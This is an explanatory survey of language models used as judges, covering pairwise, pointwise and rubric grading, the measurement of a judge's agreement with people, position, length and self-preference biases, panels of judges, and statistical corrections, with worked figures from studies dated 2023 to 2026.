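# Language models as judges: their reliability across tasks and their role in search

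## What a model judge does, and the two uses of its verdict

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A model that grades is called a judge, and the model whose work it grades is called the generator. The same model can do both. The judge receives a task, one or more answers, and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. This practice, known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), became common in 2023. Judges now grade answers on benchmarks, supply the rewards in some training runs, and choose which of several attempts an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps) should continue.

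### One request and its reply

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for model judges, close variants of which still appear in handbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Under this prompt, the model must act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers to a user's question, considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must not favour an answer for its position, its length or the assistant's name. It must give a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets so that a program can extract it. The question and the two answers come at the end of the prompt.

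In one of their examples, the question is how much Benjamin pays for five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Answer A is $115 and answer B is $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, wrote out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90, gave the total as $295 and chose B. The correct total is $280, so both answers were wrong. GPT-4 got $280 when it was given the question alone, so seeing the two answers apparently caused its error. A current model would be unlikely to get such an easy sum wrong, but the format is still the same, with the judge reading a question and two answers, explaining its reasoning and returning a letter.

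### Formats

That request was pairwise, meaning the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of outputs, because N outputs make N(N−1)/2 pairs. Ten outputs need 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first position.

In pointwise judging, the judge reads a single output and scores it, say from 1 to 10, so each answer needs only one call. Zheng and colleagues point out that such scores can miss small differences between two answers and tend to drift when the judge model changes. Some jobs still need an absolute score, such as marking a single student's solution, where the teacher has nothing to compare it with. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests judges on this task, using students' mathematics.

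In rubric-based judging, the judge works through a list of written criteria, usually answering yes or no on each, and the score is calculated from its answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says the method is growing more popular because the judge no longer has to compare two outputs or decide what separates a 6 from a 7. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the score as the total points of every criterion the reply meets, divided by the sum of the positive points and limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for advising urgent care and 4 for asking about medication, and deducts 6 for a wrong dose. A reply that advises urgent care but gets the dose wrong earns 2 points out of 12, or 0.17.

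Rubrics can be very long. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on replicating 20 machine learning papers. Its rubrics, written with the papers' own authors, contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. Each rubric is a tree. The judge grades the items at the leaves, each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the agent's score for that paper.

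Some evaluations show the judge one criterion at a time, while others show it the whole list. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both methods but made a separate request for each criterion in their main condition. They did this because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion influences the marks on the others. Separate requests require one call per criterion instead of one for the whole list.

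Any of these formats can include a reference answer, which is a known correct answer for the judge to compare with. With "$280" in the request, the bookstore judge would not have had to calculate anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends references for factual tasks where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. Where no reference exists, some judges write one first. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes a judge that answers the question before reading the candidate answers. This helps only to the extent that the judge can solve the problem.

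### Getting a number out of a judge

The simplest way to get a score from a model judge is to have it write one. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) found two problems with this. On a scale of 1 to 5, one digit (often 3) tends to make up most of the scores, and models write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many outputs tie.

Their remedy uses information that the written digit throws away. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before it writes each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. The judge's score can therefore be an average over all the digits it might have written:

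score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s runs over the permitted scores and p(s) is the probability of each. The weighted score can separate two summaries that would both receive a written 3. If the judge puts 0.5 on 3, 0.4 on 4 and 0.1 on 2 for the first summary, its score is 3.3. If it puts 0.5 on 3, 0.4 on 2 and 0.1 on 4 for the second, that score is 2.7. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it 20 times and estimated them from how often each score appeared.

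Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judge models in several formats and found that the average of a judge's score distribution beat its single most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. In 30 of 40 cases where judges scored answers and the average was used, judges that gave the score immediately did better than judges that reasoned first. Their explanation is that writing out an argument commits the judge to it, so nearly all the probability falls on one score.

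For right-or-wrong questions, the score is usually the probability that the judge's next token is "Yes" after a request ending with something like "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The judge can also reason before giving that token. To get around the problem of commitment, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) samples 32 separate lines of reasoning and averages the probability of "Yes" after each. A single faulty argument then has little effect on the score, but the judge needs 32 times as many calls.

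### Why anyone asks a model

Much of what language models write has no single correct wording. Before judges, the standard automatic measures for such text were BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. This overlap is a poor measure of meaning. If the reference reads "The committee postponed the vote until Friday", then "The committee never postponed the vote until Friday" scores far higher than "Members will now decide at the end of the week", even though it contradicts the reference. On a standard set of news summaries, Liu and colleagues measured an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.165 for one version of ROUGE and 0.514 for their GPT-4 judge, which is about three times as high but still far from perfect agreement. Hand-written rules have a similar weakness even on short answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification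 Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes".

People can read for meaning, but it takes time and money. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one replication attempt in PaperBench, while the judge that Starace and colleagues built graded one for about $66. For smaller jobs, *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric judging, reports a total of $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on single criteria, or a little over two cents each.

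### Judges, reward models and tests

Most of the judges described so far are prompted judges, which are general-purpose models not trained for grading. They are convenient because new criteria require only a new prompt. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on examples of grading. For example, the verifiers of Zhang and colleagues were trained on problems and solutions followed by the word "Yes" or "No", in some versions with written reasoning between the solution and that word.

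A reward model is also trained, but it takes a problem and an answer and outputs only a number, with no written reasoning. Outcome reward models score whole answers, and process reward models score individual steps. Zhang and colleagues give an example of an error that a reward model missed and a judge with written reasoning caught. In the problem, Tim replaces cable with streaming services, including Hulu and Disney Plus at $10 each with 20% off the pair. The solution treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it arrives at $8 instead of $16. A reward model scored this solution 0.999, while the fine-tuned judge, which reasoned step by step and averaged over its samples, scored it 0.0015. The researchers chose this example to make their point, but their judge also beat both the reward models and a prompted judge of that period over whole test sets.

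Decision models, which appeared in 2026, are a cheaper alternative to prompted LLM judges. They also accept written criteria, but return only probabilities over the permitted answers. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced LLM judges on nine sets of human-graded material. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, and each decision model was significantly less accurate than the LLM judge in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

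Unlike a model judge, an executed test runs the program or checks the database and reports what happened. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends checking whether the reservation exists. Tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they give wrong results when they require something the task didn't specify. Anthropic describes coding benchmark tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. Tests also don't measure whether code is readable or a refund email is polite, so many evaluations use tests for correctness and a judge with a rubric for these other qualities.

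*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) puts the relation between the two kinds of signal in a formula. A reward model assigns an answer any real number R. A verifier assigns it V, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. What connects them is

h(r) = Pr(V = 1 | R = r),

the chance that an answer with score r is in fact correct. A judge's score stands in the same relation to the truth. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right unless somebody has checked that h(0.9) is near 0.9, and a higher score need not even mean a better chance.

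### Measuring and searching

In measurement, the verdict goes into a reported score. The best agent's score of 21.0% in PaperBench averages many small verdicts on work that was already finished, so the verdicts did not affect the work. Some of the judge's errors cancel out in the average, and a judge that is equally harsh on all agents lowers their scores but does not change their ranking.

In search, a system uses the verdict to decide what to do next. The simplest case is reranking, or best-of-N, in which the generator writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. A single scoring error can determine the output instead of averaging out. If nine answers receive sensible scores and one wrong answer receives 0.999, the user gets the wrong answer. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the generator produces a correct answer, but also that it produces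 one the judge overrates.

A judge that seems adequate for one use may therefore help little with the other. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of the same fine-tuned judge, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a standard test with fixed pairs of answers, their accuracy differed by about four points. When reranking ten answers, the small judge scored 0.039 and the large one 0.177, on a scale where 0 means no better than the generator's default answer and 1 means picking a correct answer whenever there is one. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so formatting and style can reveal which is better, whereas reranking compares answers from the same generator. Both judges are small by today's standards, but this explanation doesn't depend on their size.

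### Generator, judge and search procedure

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) divides such systems into three parts: a generator that proposes steps or whole answers, a judge (which the paper calls a discriminator) that scores them, and a search procedure that uses the scores to decide what the generator works on next. Reranking is the simplest procedure. In iterative correction, the generator revises its best answer over several rounds until the score is high enough or stops rising. Tree search works on unfinished answers, as in Tree of Thoughts, a well-known method from 2023.

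The bookstore sum is enough to show the vocabulary. The values below are invented.

```
Start: nothing written yet
├─ A   5 × $20 = $100                             0.8
│  ├─ A1   3 × $30 = $90, running total $190      0.9
│  └─ A2   3 × $30 = $90, running total $180      0.2
├─ B   5 + $20 = $25                              0.1   pruned
└─ C   10 books × the average of the 3 prices     0.4
```

Each line is a node in the tree and stands for a state, which here is the working so far. (For an agent on a website, the state would be the page it has reached and what it has done there.) The number is the state's value, the judge's estimate of how likely the state is to lead to success. After the generator's first three proposals, the frontier (the set of states from which the search may continue) consists of A, B and C. The procedure prunes B, which removes it and everything that would have followed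 from it. It then expands A, the most promising state, which leaves A1, A2 and C on the frontier. The correct total is one step from A1.

If the judge mistakenly swaps the values of A and B, the search prunes A. Even a better generator can't help with a pruned branch, so the search reaches $280 only if the generator happens to find another way there.

### Judging unfinished work

Most of the states in that tree are unfinished. A finished answer is right or wrong, but for an unfinished one the judge has to estimate how likely this generator is to reach a correct answer from that state. An argument with no errors so far may still fail to reach a correct answer, and an error in line two may do no harm if the generator usually corrects it by line five. The same state can also deserve a much higher value with a strong generator than with a weak one.

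To train process reward models, developers often label a reasoning step by having a model continue from it several times and checking whether any continuation reaches the known answer, as V and colleagues describe. The label shows whether the model could reach the answer from that step, which is close to what a search needs but doesn't establish that the step is correct.

Judges have mostly been trained on complete answers. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to guide a search that kept the best five of ten partial solutions after every line, they had to add a note to the prompt saying that the response might be incomplete and that the judge should consider its "promise of leading to a correct final solution". The best judge had outperformed the best outcome reward model at reranking (0.177 to 0.113), but in this search the same judge did worse than the best process reward model (0.132 to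 0.195). Chen and colleagues found in early trials that their models struggled with partial programs, so they had the generator complete each partial program before the judge scored the completed versions. The new step received the highest of those scores. This method required the generator to write many more programs.

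## How a judge's accuracy is measured

Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions they wrote, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged the same pairs of answers, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. A second comparison used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply.

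GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of the MT-Bench votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 87% of the Chatbot Arena votes. People who use model judges have often cited these numbers to justify doing so.

However, the 85% excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed its choice when they swapped the order of the answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 63%. Including ties raises the number of votes from 859 to 1,343, and the percentages imply that GPT-4 and the expert agreed on only about a third of the added votes. Agreement also ranged from nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs of models to about 70% for closely matched ones, and the lower figure matters more to anyone choosing between two good models.

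### Agreement, chance and repeatability

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It flatters judges, because two raters who never read the answers would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is how often the two raters would match by chance. The chance that both raters pick a given label is the share of items the first rater gives that label times the share the second rater gives it, and p_e is the sum of these products over all labels. If both raters choose A half the time and B half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

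The same 85% agreement can be only slightly better than chance. If a judge and a human each mark 90% of answers as correct, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Chance agreement is lowest when the labels are balanced and rises as one label becomes more common.

A judge's kappa needs a human baseline, since people don't agree perfectly either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on four datasets, with two further models for reference. On PandaLM, a set of general pairwise comparisons, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 for human annotators. On a set of answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.620, above the humans' 0.562.

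If a judge agrees with human labels more often than people agree with one another, that doesn't always mean the judge is better than people. Researchers often compare the judge with a pooled human label, such as a majority vote, which is steadier than any one person's verdict. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also points out that selecting items on which people disagreed lowers measured human agreement, and even a human in the judge's role would then appear to beat the other humans. The paper proposes treating the judge as one more rater and comparing its average agreement with each person to the people's average agreement with one another.

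Two other measures need no human labels. Repeatability, or test-retest reliability, is a judge's agreement with itself across repeats of the same request. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied all these measures to 21 judges from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert votes, JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. They also switched off or limited the reasoning that some models normally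 do before answering, so those models may judge better in ordinary use.

The table gives results for seven of the judges. Repeatability, position bias and flip rate were measured on MT-Bench. Position bias is the difference between one half and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first, when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | Repeatability | Position bias | Flip rate |
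|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.956 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.812 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 0.114 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 | 0.868 | 0.715 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 |
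| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.804 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.645 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 |

Norman and colleagues' main finding is "kappa deflation", in which a judge's kappa is far lower than its raw agreement. On MT-Bench, the gap was 34 to 41 points for every judge, and they conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates what judges can do.

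The gap between agreement and kappa is too large to fit Norman and colleagues' own estimate of chance agreement on MT-Bench, which is about one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, has an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which together imply a chance agreement of (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69. Two balanced labels would give 0.5 and three would give 0.33. With chance agreement at one third, an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77. Norman and colleagues also attribute the large gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, but balance minimizes chance agreement and so makes the gap smaller.

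Ties probably explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The paper's raw agreement excludes items that people labelled as ties, while its kappa seems to include all three MT-Bench labels (A, B and tie). If the three labels are about equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties. So about half of the 34-point gap comes from including ties, and the other half from correcting for chance. If ties were excluded and A and B were equally common, kappa would be about 0.70 and the gap 15 points.

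Raw agreement overstates a judge's skill, but by much less than the headline suggests. The low MT-Bench kappas mostly reflect frequent disagreement between judges and people about which answers are equally good. RewardBench has no ties in its labels, and there the average gap is about 10 points, roughly what the formula predicts. The JudgeBench kappas also need some caution. The figures imply a chance agreement of 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, but two judges that each match over 95% of the same labels should have almost the same chance agreement.

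The finding that judges' rankings change between benchmarks is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. By raw agreement, which avoids the problem with kappa, it still fell from 7th to 19th. Eleven of the judges moved by at least four places. Some of this movement is noise, because the raw agreement of all 21 judges on MT-Bench lies within about six points, and sampling error is close to one point. On JudgeBench the range is 32 points. A judge that matches people's preferences as well as other judges do may therefore be far worse than them at telling a correct answer from a wrong one.

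A judge can be repeatable but biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992, and also the largest position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 1 for repeatability. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking position bias whenever repeatability is above 0.95.

### Position and length bias

Position bias was severe in early judges. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of answers similar in quality. They then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs and favoured the first answer on 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 24% and favoured the first on 75%. Its consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its bias came from the name "Assistant A".

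These pairs were deliberately hard, but newer judges are clearly better. In the 2026 data, nine of the 21 judges had a position bias below 0.04, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 0.002. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, had a bias of 0.125, so a model's brand is not a reliable predictor of its bias. The bias also tends to be worse on harder questions. The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.127 to 0.380. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, changing only about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts.

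A low position bias doesn't guarantee a low flip rate. Minimax M2.7 changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, but the changes went about equally in both directions, so its position bias was only 0.020. It was also the least repeatable judge in the consistency test, so some of the changes after the swap were probably random.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a win only if the same answer wins both times. With many pairs, putting the answers in random order also works, because the bias then helps each model about equally often. This takes half as many judgments but leaves the errors in individual verdicts.

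Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of content. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.

Length bias has shrunk a great deal, but it hasn't disappeared. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, which changes only their length, and their measure of the bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and still about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and suggest that length bias is no longer much of a practical concern. That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation across ordinary answers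 can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what the extra words say.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours text that it or a similar model wrote. This is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They concluded that their data couldn't show whether the models had a self-preference.

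One solution is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank other judges give it. If the other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is 2. This method doesn't penalize a model for writing good answers, because the other judges rank those answers highly too.

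Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in many earlier measurements of self-preference. Researchers had counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. But the judge couldn't solve these questions, so it may have been guessing. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer than the substitute.

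About half of the results from four earlier studies lost statistical significance when rerun this way with 16 models and 9 datasets. On a reading comprehension test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of self-preference. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but the abstract uses that figure for something else, so the exact share is unclear.

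Some real self-preference remained after the correction, and in one family it grew with model size. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none. The 7-billion-parameter model showed an excess of 4.9 points, the 14-billion one 9.2 and the 32-billion one 11.9. This is weak evidence about today's judges, because the models date from 2024 and a panel of other language models decided which answers were better. But it gives some reason to doubt that the problem disappears as models improve.

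A judge may favour its own text because it favours text that it finds predictable, as its own usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this by comparing only the outputs that each judge found most predictable, using a ratio on which 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Predictability could therefore explain most of the effect in medicine but not in code. Recognition seems to matter more, since the ratio on the coding benchmark was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

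Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models make selections instead of writing text, so that style couldn't reveal the author. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. When selections of equal quality were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding authorship is therefore worthwhile, though the style of ordinary text may still reveal it.

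Using a different model as judge reduces bias only if the two models are different enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, including pairs of models built on Qwen. In nine of the twelve Qwen pairings, the judge favoured the other Qwen-based model.

### Repeated calls and panels

Some of a judge's error is noise, which varies from call to call, and some is bias, which stays the same. Averaging K independent calls reduces the variance of the noise to 1/K of its original size but leaves the bias unchanged. Taking a majority vote can increase the error. If a judge picks the wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority of five independent calls picks it 68% of the time. Unlike repeating the call, swapping the order of the answers can offset a preference for the first position, because that preference helps a different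 answer in each order.

Yang and colleagues found that calling the same judge repeatedly adds little accuracy. They sampled each judge several times, at a temperature high enough for its verdicts to vary, and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of repeated calls was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax. When predicting majority-vote accuracy on LLMBar, a formula that assumed independent votes was off by a median of 7.8 points, while one that included the correlation was off by 0.8.

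A panel of different models should do better, since models from different companies might make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The task was natural language inference, in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth for each item was the majority label of 100 people. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

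n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. However many judges with that correlation somebody adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 72.0%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimated that only a small part of this gap arose because some items were hard for all the judges.

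The best single judge did as well as the panel on this dataset (71.8%) and better on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. That comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which judge is best until the human labels are available. Individually, the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel still protects against choosing a poor one. Yang and colleagues also found that mixed juries did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent, so using several model families isn't enough to make the errors independent.

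### Correcting a judged score

If more votes can't remove a bias, human labels can at least measure it. Suppose a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The pass rate that it reports is

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

and solving for the true pass rate gives

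true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge accepts 60% of a model's answers, and its sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample of human labels at 0.9 and 0.7, the model's true accuracy is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50. In a set of 100 answers, the judge would accept 90% of the 50 correct ones (45) and 30% of the 50 wrong ones (15), which gives the observed total of 60.

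The corrected figure is only as accurate as the two estimates used to calculate it. If the specificity were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the true rate would be 0.40. With fifty labelled wrong answers, a specificity estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065, so an error of 0.1 wouldn't be surprising. The error rates can also differ between kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these error rates in the estimate itself and, in one version, lets them vary across regions of the outputs.

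Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the judge's average error directly instead of using its error rates. It takes the judge's average score over a large set of answers and adds the average of the human score minus the judge score on a small, randomly chosen set. If the judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers, and on another 100 it passes 62 while people pass 53, the estimate is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15. It also recommends tuning the judge's prompt on separate data, since a judge will look too accurate on the examples used to improve it.

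Both methods treat the human labels as true. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people make mistakes, the estimated error rates describe how well the judge agrees with those people, not with the truth. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but the correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the human's among answers of the same true quality. This seems doubtful, since a fluent wrong answer can fool both.

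### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any such correction can achieve. They start from the premise that a judge's bias changes with the model it evaluates, so one correction won't work for all models. In the worst case, the judge reverses the ranking. For example, a judge might be right about 80 of the 100 questions on a true-or-false test and wrong about the other 20. One model answers those 80 correctly and 5 of the others, while a better model answers the same 80 correctly and 15 of the others. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as errors and wrong answers as correct. It therefore gives the first model 95 and the second 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

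A judge can agree with the ground truth most of the time and still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's agreement with the ground truth is r, its estimate of a model's score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Without further information, the judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For a judge with 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points, while leading models often differ by one or two.

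Somebody therefore has to collect human labels for each new model, and the judge's contribution is to reduce how many. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones for the model under test. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, a set of human labels is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size. For the judge in the example above, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a true pass rate of 0.5, ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6. A hundred human labels plus any number of judge verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 160 human labels would alone.

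Their main theorem covers models that are at least as good as the judge. If the judge's agreement with the ground truth is at least 0.5 but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. Suppose a new model gets 95 of 100 answers right. A judge with 95% agreement might reject all five wrong answers but also five correct ones. Half of its rejections would then be mistakes, and the factor would be 1.9.

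The theorem assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and uses no information about the questions beyond the scores. The limit also holds for PPI when the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no. In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts was below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

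The models in those experiments are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. It matters most when a laboratory releases a model that is better than every available judge. The limit can be higher on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. It rises from 2 to 8 if the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model. A judge with a reference answer may well be that accurate, but one that has to solve the problem itself probably won't be.

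### When human labels are scarce

Several papers from 2026 deal with projects that have only a handful of human labels, or labels from many people who each saw a few items. A small set of human votes may not produce a ranking, because the usual statistical method assigns infinite strength to a model that has won all of its few comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) avoids this by starting from the combined verdicts of up to 21 judges and using the human comparisons to calibrate them. When judge verdicts were also scarce, revising the judges' consensus with the human votes worked better than relying on that consensus.

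A larger panel of judges also needs more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats panel design as a problem of dividing a fixed number of labels between learning how to weight each judge and checking that the weighting works. An extra judge is worth including only if there are enough labels to show what it adds.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a judge can replace a human annotator when different people labelled different items. It compares agreement within groups of human annotators with agreement within mixed groups that include the judge. The test is unreliable when people hardly agree with each other, because a judge whose verdicts carry no information can then match their level of agreement. The paper therefore recommends using it only where human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2.

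## Which tasks judges grade well and which they do not

A judge's accuracy on one kind of task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human judges on 20 language-processing tasks, and researchers have since tested judges in programming, medicine, law and teaching. Some of these studies count a verdict as correct if it matches the result of an executed test, while others compare it with one expert's grade or the average of several people's ratings. A low accuracy figure may therefore reflect the standard used as much as the judge's ability.

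### Code

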